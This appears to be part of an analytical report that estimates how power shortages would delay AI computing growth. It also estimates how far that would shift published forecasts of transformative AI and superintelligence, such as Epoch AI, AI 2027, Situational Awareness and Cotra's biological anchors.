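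The International Energy Agency reports a memory-chip shortage, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can finish. The shortage has not stopped the 2.5-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's sales data. It may be slowing that growth, but the sales figures alone cannot show whether it is. Epoch AI expects total chip production and investment to become the main limits on the leading developers within a few years, as they run out of other companies' computing power to take over.

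On this evidence, power already limits some companies and regions in the United States, but chips are still scarce enough that neither is clearly the binding constraint worldwide. That could change in 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects four times as much new US capacity as in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data-centre developers will be 32 GW, or 34%, short of the power they need through 2028 (reported by Singh, 2026, in *Explained*). This implies that they will need about 94 GW and have about 62 GW (own calculation).

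A power shortage on that scale should reduce chip orders, since few buyers would keep paying for racks that sit in warehouses. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal noted in October that chip makers were not yet warning of a problem, possibly because even they cannot tell how many of their chips are idle.

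## How much later the computing power would arrive

None of the four forecasts estimates how much later its computing power would arrive if electricity fell short. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives a range for the largest training run possible by 2030, but doesn't estimate when a run that missed that date would become possible. Dean and Aschenbrenner do not work out a case in which the power comes late, and Cotra's model has no term for power supply. The delays below are this report's own calculations, except where a source is named.

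The closest published figure is a delay of about five years, from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects that cluster around 2035, because bigger projects take longer from plan to product and investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and that the added time accumulates. With a five-year delay, the stock would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average (own calculation, from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035).

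Electricity accounts for only part of that delay. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large power plant and four to five for a new chip factory, so at the largest scale the factories limit how soon the computing power arrives. But buyers now wait five years for a large gas turbine, so a power plant that needs one would take at least as long as the factory.

### Two kinds of shortfall

Suppose that compute is due to grow G-fold a year and a power shortage reduces it by a factor k. If growth then continues at the old rate, compute reaches the planned level d years late, where Gᵈ = k. Taking logarithms gives:

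compute delay = ln k ÷ ln G

With half the power, k is 2. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles in six months, so the delay is six months. Every later milestone also slips by six months.

A shortage can also slow the growth itself, from G-fold to g-fold a year. A tenfold gain then takes ln 10 ÷ ln g years instead of ln 10 ÷ ln G, and the difference is the delay:

compute delay per tenfold gain = ln 10 × (1/ln g − 1/ln G)

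If computing power grows more slowly, the delay gets longer over time. When growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, each tenfold increase takes 3.3 years instead of 1.7. The first arrives 1.7 years late, the second 3.3 years late and the third 5 years late. After five years, there is 1/32 as much computing power as there would have been with fourfold growth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled slower growth in spending and also found that more distant milestones are delayed longer. *Slowdown After 2028* gives an extreme example, also based on spending. If AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

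A real power shortage would probably fall between the two kinds. Epoch AI thought that suppliers could greatly expand power within three to five years of deciding to do so, which suggests a few slow years and then a recovery. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a similar path for data centres' electricity demand, in which bottlenecks make fast growth less likely in the near term but a higher case is possible after 2030. If growth falls from G to g for n years and then returns to G, the lasting delay is n × (1 − ln g ÷ ln G). Three years of twofold instead of fourfold annual growth would cause a delay of 1.5 years, and five years would cause a delay of 2.5. Growth faster than G afterwards would shorten the delay.

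### Half the planned power

If Epoch AI's 2030 training run got only half the power it needs, it would be six months late, because training compute quadruples each year in that forecast. The same shortfall would cause a seven-month delay for Aschenbrenner's largest cluster, which grows 3.16-fold a year, and for AI 2027's leading company, whose compute grows 3.4-fold a year. AI 2027's world stock of chips grows only 2.25-fold a year, so it would arrive ten months late.

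In the biological-anchors model, the compute that a buyer can afford depends on both price and spending, so it has no single growth rate. Computing per dollar has been doubling every two years. If spending also doubled every two years, compute would double every year, and halving the power would delay a given amount of compute by 12 months. If spending stayed level, the delay would be two years. Both spending scenarios are illustrations, not Cotra's inputs.

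The same shortfall causes a longer delay when growth is slower. At the 1.25-fold yearly growth that *Europe 2031* projects by 2031, making up for the loss of half the power would take just over three years.

A shortfall of half is large, but some published figures come close to it. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run in 2030 will need up to 16 GW, twice the 8 GW that Epoch AI had earlier expected a developer to have. If both figures were right, the run would be six months late. Morgan Stanley estimates that US data-centre developers will be 34% short of power through 2028. If AI lost the same percentage as other uses, Epoch AI's run and Aschenbrenner's cluster would each be about four months late.

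The formula can also overstate the delay. Epoch AI expects 8 GW to be available, and half of that, 4 GW, is two-thirds of what its run needs, so the delay would be only three and a half months. In AI 2027, operators could switch off their least efficient chips first. Half of the 62 GW planned for December 2027 is 31 GW, which could run 56 million H100e of that year's chips at 550 watts per H100e, compared with 50 million at the average wattage for all chips. This would shorten the delay from ten months to eight and a half.

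### A small change in Epoch AI's growth rate

The next table shows how much the power left for AI in Epoch AI's supply estimate depends on the growth of all US data centres (own calculation). The data centres start with 40 GW in 2024. Uses other than AI take 37 GW of that and grow by 8% a year, and the largest training run gets 26% of what is left.

| Yearly growth of US data centres | All data centres in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run |
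|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 12 GW | 3.2 GW |
| 12.7% | 82 GW | 23 GW | 6.0 GW |
| 15% (Epoch AI's central value) | 93 GW | 34 GW | 8.8 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 61 GW | 16 GW |
| 26% | 160 GW | 101 GW | 26 GW |

The 15% row is slightly higher than Epoch AI's own 30 GW and 8 GW, which it rounded along the way.

Cutting annual growth from 15% to 10% removes less than a quarter of total data-centre capacity in 2030 but almost two-thirds of the capacity available for AI. The largest training run would have 3.2 GW, about half of what it needs. The first formula gives a delay of almost six months, which is too short because growth doesn't return to its old rate. Around 2030, the power left for AI would be growing by only 19% a year. With chips improving by 28% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold each year, and closing the gap would take about 18 months.

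The result also depends on how the shortage is divided among users of data centres. If they all lost the same percentage of their power, AI would keep 26 GW and the largest run could have 6.7 GW, enough to stay on schedule.

Growth of 10% now looks too low. Gartner expects data centres' electricity use worldwide to grow by 26% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Goldman Sachs expects US capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, slightly more than the 15% row gives for 2030. The power left for AI is sensitive to the growth rate, so a few years of growth well above 15% would leave it far more than Epoch AI assumed.

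There is some evidence that proposals for new data centres are slowing. The energy analysts Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their project pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (Munis 2026). But 25 GW is still about three times the capacity that US data centres added in all of 2025, so proposals could fall much further before a lack of them limited growth.

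### AI 2027 with slower growth in power

Dean's forecast needs the power of the world's AI data centres to more than double in 2027, from 29 to 62 GW. Suppose it grows 1.5-fold a year instead (own calculation):

1. Power reaches 43.5 GW at the end of 2027, an increase of 14.5 GW.
2. At 550 watts each, the new power can run 26 million H100e. With the 40 million already in use, the world has about 66 million instead of 100 million.
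3. The other 34 million start up during 2028. If they also draw 550 watts, they need 18.5 GW, and the world reaches 100 million about ten and a half months late.
4. If the chips made in 2028 draw only 430 watts, an efficiency gain of 28%, the delay is eight and a half months.

A growth rate of 1.5 is realistic, since Gartner's figures imply almost exactly that for AI data centres in 2027. But the starting point of 29 GW at the end of 2026 is out of date, because the world already had about that much at the end of 2025.

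With the corrected power per chip, the stock at the end of 2026 would be 45 million H100e and need 59 GW. If power then grew 1.5-fold in 2027, the world could run about 77 million H100e by the end of that year and would reach 100 million five to six and a half months late. The delay is shorter than with Dean's own figures because reaching 100 million on time requires power to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027, to 110 GW, rather than 2.1-fold.

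The leading company could be delayed less than the world as a whole. Dean forecasts that its share of the world's computing power will grow about 1.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2028, the company would reach its planned computing power about five months late, based on his original figures.

### Aschenbrenner's largest cluster

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the power of the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years, while the record power of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. At that rate, each tenfold gain would take nine months longer than he forecasts.

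So far better chips have made up for the difference, and the largest site's computing power has kept to his schedule. The delay would appear only if chips stopped improving or the growth in power slowed further.

### No more power at all

In the most extreme case, AI data centres would get no additional power. On Dean's figures, the 29 GW in use at the end of 2026 could run at most 53 million H100e at 550 watts each, even if owners replaced every older chip. The 60 million H100e that he expects factories to make in 2027 would be enough to replace them all, but owners would have to scrap 40 million H100e of working hardware. With the corrected figures, 59 GW could run 63 million H100e at 930 watts each.

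Running 100 million on 29 GW would require chips 1.9 times as efficient as those of 2027. At a gain of 28% a year, that would take 2.6 years, and owners would then have to replace everything again.

If a training run's power and length stay fixed, its compute grows only as fast as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves by 28% a year, a tenfold gain in compute takes 9.3 years, compared with 1.7 years at Epoch AI's fourfold annual growth. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI now reports for AI hardware, it takes 6.8 years. On Aschenbrenner's assumption of a constant 1 kW per H100-equivalent, compute would not grow at all.

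A worldwide freeze is very unlikely because so much capacity is already under construction. The scenario is useful mainly for setting an upper limit on the delay.

### The delays by forecast

The table shows the results (own calculation). The last column assumes that chips improve by 28% a year, that owners keep replacing old chips and that training runs stay the same length.

| Forecast | Planned yearly growth | Half the power | Slower growth | No more power, per tenfold gain |
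|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4-fold | 6 months | 18 months, if US data centres grow 10% a year | 7.7 years |
| AI 2027, leading company | 3.4-fold | 7 months | 5 months, if AI power grows 1.5-fold a year and the company's share keeps rising | 7.4 years |
| Situational Awareness, largest cluster | 3.16-fold | 7 months | 9 months per tenfold gain, if power doubles every ten months and chips stay at 1 kW | 7.3 years |
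| AI 2027, 100 million H100e worldwide | 2.25-fold | 10 months | 8.5 to 10.5 months, if AI power grows 1.5-fold a year | 6.5 years |
| Biological anchors, illustration | 2-fold | 12 months | 3.4 years per tenfold gain, if power grows 10% a year and chips improve by 28% | 6.0 years |

The slower-growth cases use different assumptions, so they can't be used to rank the forecasts. The other two columns can be compared, and they give opposite rankings because faster planned growth makes up for a single shortfall sooner but loses more when growth stops.

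These delays can overlap with delays from other causes. If chips for a cluster arrive six months late anyway, a six-month wait for power at the same site may not delay the cluster any further.

### What would shorten the delay

Epoch AI expected developers who were short of power to train for longer, but this can delay a model more than waiting for the power would. At half the power, a seven-month run would take 14 months and finish seven months late. A developer who waited six months for the missing power and then trained at full power would finish a month sooner.

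Longer training runs help more when growth is slow. If US data centres grow by 10% a year, extending the run from seven months to 8.6, about the longest that makes sense, would provide a fifth more compute. That would shorten the wait to start the run by about five months, but the run itself would take about a month and a half longer.

A company with half its planned power could keep training on schedule by taking power from other uses. According to Epoch AI, AI power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users, so the company would have to cut everything except training to a quarter of what it had planned. It would lose much of the revenue that persuades investors to pay for the next cluster, and many of the experiments that produce better methods.

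Some forecasts already assign part of this reserve to training. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate gives training 80% of a company's capacity, so moving the other 20% to training would save only two months. In late 2027, AI 2027's leading company uses 20% of its compute for training runs and 13% for outside customers. If it moved the customers' share to training, it could do 1.65 times as much training and save about five months. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that leading developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

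A leading company can also take computing power from other users, who still have much of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. But if the world had only half the expected computing power, AI 2027's leading company would need 30 to 40% of it, instead of 15 to 20%, to make up the difference.

**Building abroad.** *Europe 2031* lists announced data centre projects of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which total almost 24 GW. That is slightly more than the 20 GW shortfall US AI data centres would face in 2030 if Epoch AI's estimates of supply and demand were both right. But *Europe 2031* already counts growth outside the United States in its world total, so these projects are not spare capacity that American companies could use to make up the shortfall.

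Building abroad may not be quicker either. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that US projects move faster than those in most other countries. It also warns that grid and permit limits are tightening in the United States, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. Moving abroad would save time only if the foreign site had power ready and the developer could get chips to it.

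**Spreading a training run over several sites** helps only when a developer has enough power in total but not at any one site. A developer with 6 GW divided equally among three sites could otherwise use only 2 GW for one run, which would mean a delay of nine and a half months at fourfold annual growth. Network capacity is unlikely to prevent this. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that links between data centres could carry 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

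**More efficient chips.** Situational Awareness suggests designers might trade some speed for better efficiency if power became scarce. With no additional power, raising the yearly gain in efficiency from 28% to 40% would bring a tenfold increase in compute forward by two and a half years. Owners would get this benefit only as fast as they replaced their existing chips.

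## How far the dates for transformative AI would move

A power shortage can delay an AI capability by less than it delays new computing power, because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Forecasters disagree about how much progress researchers would make without more computing power, and this disagreement affects the dates more than any other.

### Whether better methods need more computing power

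Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, as Epoch AI estimates. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes 0.9 years. If AI data centres got no more power, training compute would grow only as fast as chips become more efficient, about 1.28-fold a year. The effect on dates depends on what happens to the methods (own calculation):

- **Methods improve regardless.** They still get three times better each year, so effective compute grows 3.8-fold and a tenfold gain takes 1.7 years.
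- **Methods improve only as fast as experiments grow.** Measured in logarithms, compute growth falls to 18% of its old rate (ln 1.28 ÷ ln 4). If algorithmic progress falls in proportion, methods improve 1.2-fold a year and a tenfold gain takes 5.2 years.

Each tenfold gain therefore takes nine months longer in the first case and more than four years longer in the second.

A one-off shortfall moves the dates much less. Losing half the power delays compute by six months, but if algorithmic progress does not depend on compute, a capability arrives only 3.3 months late (ln 2 ÷ ln 12 years). If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, it eventually falls six months behind too, and the capability arrives six months late (own calculation).

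The date for transformative AI can also move by more than the compute delay. If a company cuts experiments to keep its next training run on schedule, the run finishes on time but uses worse methods than planned.

The historical record doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale, but the remaining third may also have depended on growing numbers of chips for experiments. Computing power and research staff have grown while methods have improved, so it is hard to tell how much progress better methods would have produced alone.

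In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR expects limits on computing power to slow progress somewhat, and companies to partly offset the slowdown by investing more in algorithms.

### A model of slower compute growth

METR's measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues modelled what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly, using two relationships:

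time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

C is training compute, A is the gain from better methods, and E is the computing power used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E.

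Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates. From this, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven (own calculation).

In the model, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute follows OpenAI's own spending projections, growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slowing. If AI must complete tasks 80% of the time, the milestone would come seven years late. This delay is longer because the stricter milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it falls in the period of slower growth. This slowdown comes from spending, but an equal slowdown caused by power would have the same effect in the model.

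The researchers tested part of it by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share methods but used different amounts of training compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test the more contested assumption that experiments determine how fast methods improve.

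The slope also flattened slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon.

The paper's main model leaves out research staff. In a variant that includes them, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%, so staff make little difference in that case, but they would matter much more if power stopped growing. The variant gives compute a weight of about one-third in improving methods and staff two-thirds, and has OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. With those weights and a starting rate of 3-fold a year, methods would still improve about 1.8-fold a year without new power, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take 2.8 years (own calculation). That is closer to the first extreme than to the second. But a company short of compute might also hire more slowly, and as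 AI takes over research, more of the labour will run on chips.

Progress in methods would also slow gradually. In the model this adjustment is short, which is reasonable while compute grows quickly. In a compute freeze it would take years, because the same number of experiments would keep producing improvements, though at a falling rate. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of improvement (λ = 1), the first tenfold gain after the freeze would take about three years and the second about four and a half (own calculation). The 5.2-year figure in the second extreme applies only in the long run.

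Whitfill and colleagues also rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more chips. If one began, the delays they forecast would no longer apply.

The delay also depends on the starting trend. METR's paper counts about eight doublings from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model to a horizon of one month. At the old pace, that takes 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the successor to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* models, puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, eight doublings would end in August 2027 (own calculation), before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. The four-year delay to the one-month milestone could then disappear, although the 80% milestone could still be delayed.

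### AI Futures' successive models

The AI Futures Project's revisions are the closest thing to a published estimate of how much computing power affects its dates. One of the project's April 2025 models extrapolated time horizons to a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers much faster and in many copies. With median settings, the model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon came sooner than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year over this period.

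With median settings, the December 2025 model gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The project splits the five-year difference into approximate parts:

| Change to the model | Later by |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

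About two of the five years involve slower growth in computing power, although the project does not separate this from slower growth in staff. It expects growth to slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, so anyone who adds a separate delay for electricity to its dates may count part of the shortage twice.

Other assumptions move the date further. Kokotajlo's settings give 2029 for an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. If time horizons grow exponentially rather than superexponentially, the date becomes 2034. If they grow exponentially with a doubling time of four months, it becomes 2030. In notes on the model's sensitivity analysis, a reader likewise singles out the shape of the trend, the current doubling time and the time horizon that an automated coder needs.

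New evidence has also moved the dates by more than the model's allowance for slower growth in compute and staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later update that year reported slightly shorter timelines again. Evidence about AI capabilities affected these forecasts more than anything the forecasters had learned about power.

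### Why the later stages need less new power

In *AI 2027*, training compute only doubles in the nine months or so between the automated coder and superintelligence, and most of the progress comes from AI systems improving methods. If the scenario's fourfold research speed-up applied to Epoch AI's estimate of how fast methods improve, they would improve 81-fold a year, which would make up for a missing doubling of compute in about two months (own calculation).

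Running AIs as researchers would also take few chips at that point. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will be able to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. With half the chips, running as many copies would take 12% (own calculation). The company would lose more from having fewer chips for experiments.

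The original takeoff model, which covered the steps after the superhuman coder, assumed no growth in compute, so a halt in new power could not change its results. The arrival date of the superhuman coder itself is more sensitive to a halt, because the training runs and experiments that lead to it depend on several years of compute growth. Any delay there would also delay the later milestones.

The December 2025 model gives new compute a larger role in the later stages. It focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If only taste improves, with no extra compute or better coding, each doubling of research speed comes faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Some simulations stall before superintelligence until more compute becomes available.

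A later start can therefore also mean a slower takeoff. In an exchange below the published model, a reader noted that one setting gave 2.7 years from automated coder to superintelligence. One of the developers then tried settings that delayed the automated coder to about January 2040, and the same step took about 4.2 years. Changing a different setting to get the same late start gave the same duration. The developer thought the step took longer mainly because compute grows more slowly by then. Kokotajlo suspects that a late takeoff might instead be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated.

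All of this concerns new power. The later stages still need the power that runs existing chips, and losing some of it would slow experiments immediately.

### Situational Awareness before and after 10 GW

The effect of a power shortfall on Aschenbrenner's forecast depends heavily on when it comes. If the largest cluster stays at 1 GW until the end of 2027, effective compute will be four orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, one fewer than his best guess. If AGI needs only four, its forecast date does not change.

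If transformative AI needs five orders of magnitude, the date moves by one to two years (own calculation). Computing power and methods each add half an order of magnitude a year, so the fifth would arrive at the end of 2028 if the cluster started growing again. If the cluster stayed at 1 GW and only methods improved, it would arrive at the end of 2029, or later if better methods needed more experiments.

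If AGI had already arrived by the 10 GW step, a later power shortfall would matter only for superintelligence. Under Aschenbrenner's "this decade or bust" argument, losing the step from 10 to 100 GW removes one of more than ten roughly equal chances of reaching AGI. This lowers the probability of AGI this decade by up to a tenth, for example from 60% to 54% (own calculation), and the lost probability moves into the 2030s.

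The date for superintelligence could move further, by five years, if superintelligence needs the trillion-dollar cluster and that cluster comes around 2035 as Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI also warns that slower compute growth would allow fewer or smaller experiments, making new methods harder to find.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

The clearest published evidence for these models comes from inputs that grew faster than expected. Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with its original settings. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithmic progress have both outpaced his expectations, and an updated version gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The inputs moved the median by roughly a decade, though the comparison doesn't show how much of that shift came from compute. The related *GATE* model gives 2034 with its median parameters.

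In Davidson's model, slower growth would lengthen both the time until AI can do 20% of tasks and the gap between 20% and 100%. At the rates calculated above, each order of magnitude of that gap would take 1.7 to 5.2 years if power stopped growing, instead of 0.9. Research automation would shorten both the original time and the delay.

Cotra's dates can be adjusted in a similar way. This illustration assumes that affordable compute would normally double every year and that better methods halve the compute required every 16 months. If, from 2026, power grows by only 10% a year and chips' energy efficiency by 28%, compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of doubling. If progress in methods is unaffected, the wait from 2026 to each date becomes 41% longer. The table applies this to the dates Cotra gave in 2022 (own calculation).

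| Probability of transformative AI | Cotra's date | With slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2030 | 2032 |
| 35% | 2036 | 2040 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2046 |
| 60% | 2050 | 2060 |

If methods slowed in proportion to compute, the median would move to 2054. These cases are severe because they assume that power for AI grows by no more than 10% a year for decades.

Epoch AI lets readers run similar tests in its Direct Approach model by changing the growth of investment and hardware efficiency. Algorithmic progress is a separate input, so a reader who thinks it depends on experiments would have to lower it too, or the model will understate the delay.

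### Why the spread may widen more than the median moves

A power limit does not delay AGI if AGI arrives first, as it would if AGI were one year away and the limit began in two. If AGI needs a large increase in effective compute, most of the remaining growth happens at the slower rate imposed by the limit, so AGI arrives later.

For example, suppose AGI requires up to six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Effective compute grows 12-fold a year for two years, then power permanently stops growing. The table gives the years until AGI (own calculation), using the long-run rates for both extremes.

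| Percentile of the forecast | No power limit | Limit, methods improve regardless | Limit, methods depend on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 25th | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50th | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 75th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14 |
| 90th | 5.0 | 7.5 | 19 |

The median date moves later by either eight months or three and a half years, and the 90th percentile by either two and a half years or almost fourteen. If the limit began a year later, the median wouldn't move at all. Assuming a permanent freeze exaggerates the delays. If power supply recovered, the late dates would move earlier, but the early dates would stay the same.

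Existing forecasts already have a long tail of later dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The AI Futures Project attributes the long tail partly to slower growth in compute and labour in later years. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar argument about money and data.

A power shortage may barely change the chance of transformative AI in the next two years but greatly reduce the chance in the five years after that. A forecaster who reports only a median will therefore hide much of the shortage's effect.

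### Dates and sensitivities compared

The table shows how far the dates would move under two kinds of shortfall. Where the half-power column gives a range, the lower figure assumes that methods improve regardless of compute, and the higher figure assumes that their improvement depends on it. All shifts were calculated for this report, except those for *AI 2027* under slower growth and for Whitfill and colleagues. The confidence ratings are judgements about the shifts, not the forecast dates.

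| Forecast and endpoint | Date | Half the power | Slower growth | Confidence in the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, feasible run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 | 6 months | 18 months, if US data centres grow 10% a year | Fairly high, because the endpoint is an amount of compute |
| *AI 2027*, automated coder | March 2027 in the scenario; mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's early 2026 update | 4–7 months | About 1 year, from compute and staff together | Moderate |
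| Situational Awareness, AGI | 2027 | 4–7 months before the 10 GW step, none after it | 0–2 years, if the largest cluster stays at 1 GW until the end of 2027 | Low, because the compute AGI needs is unknown |
| Biological anchors, transformative AI | Median 2040 (Cotra, 2022) | 7–12 months | 6–14 years, if power grows 10% a year | Low, because the growth rates are illustrative |
| Davidson's model, AGI | 2040 originally; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data | 3–6 months, at Epoch AI's growth rates | 0.8–4.3 years per tenfold gain, if power stops growing | Low, because the calculation leaves out research automation |
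| Whitfill and colleagues, one-month time horizon | 2029 on the old trend | – | 4 years, under OpenAI's spending projections | Low to moderate, because the trend has since sped up |
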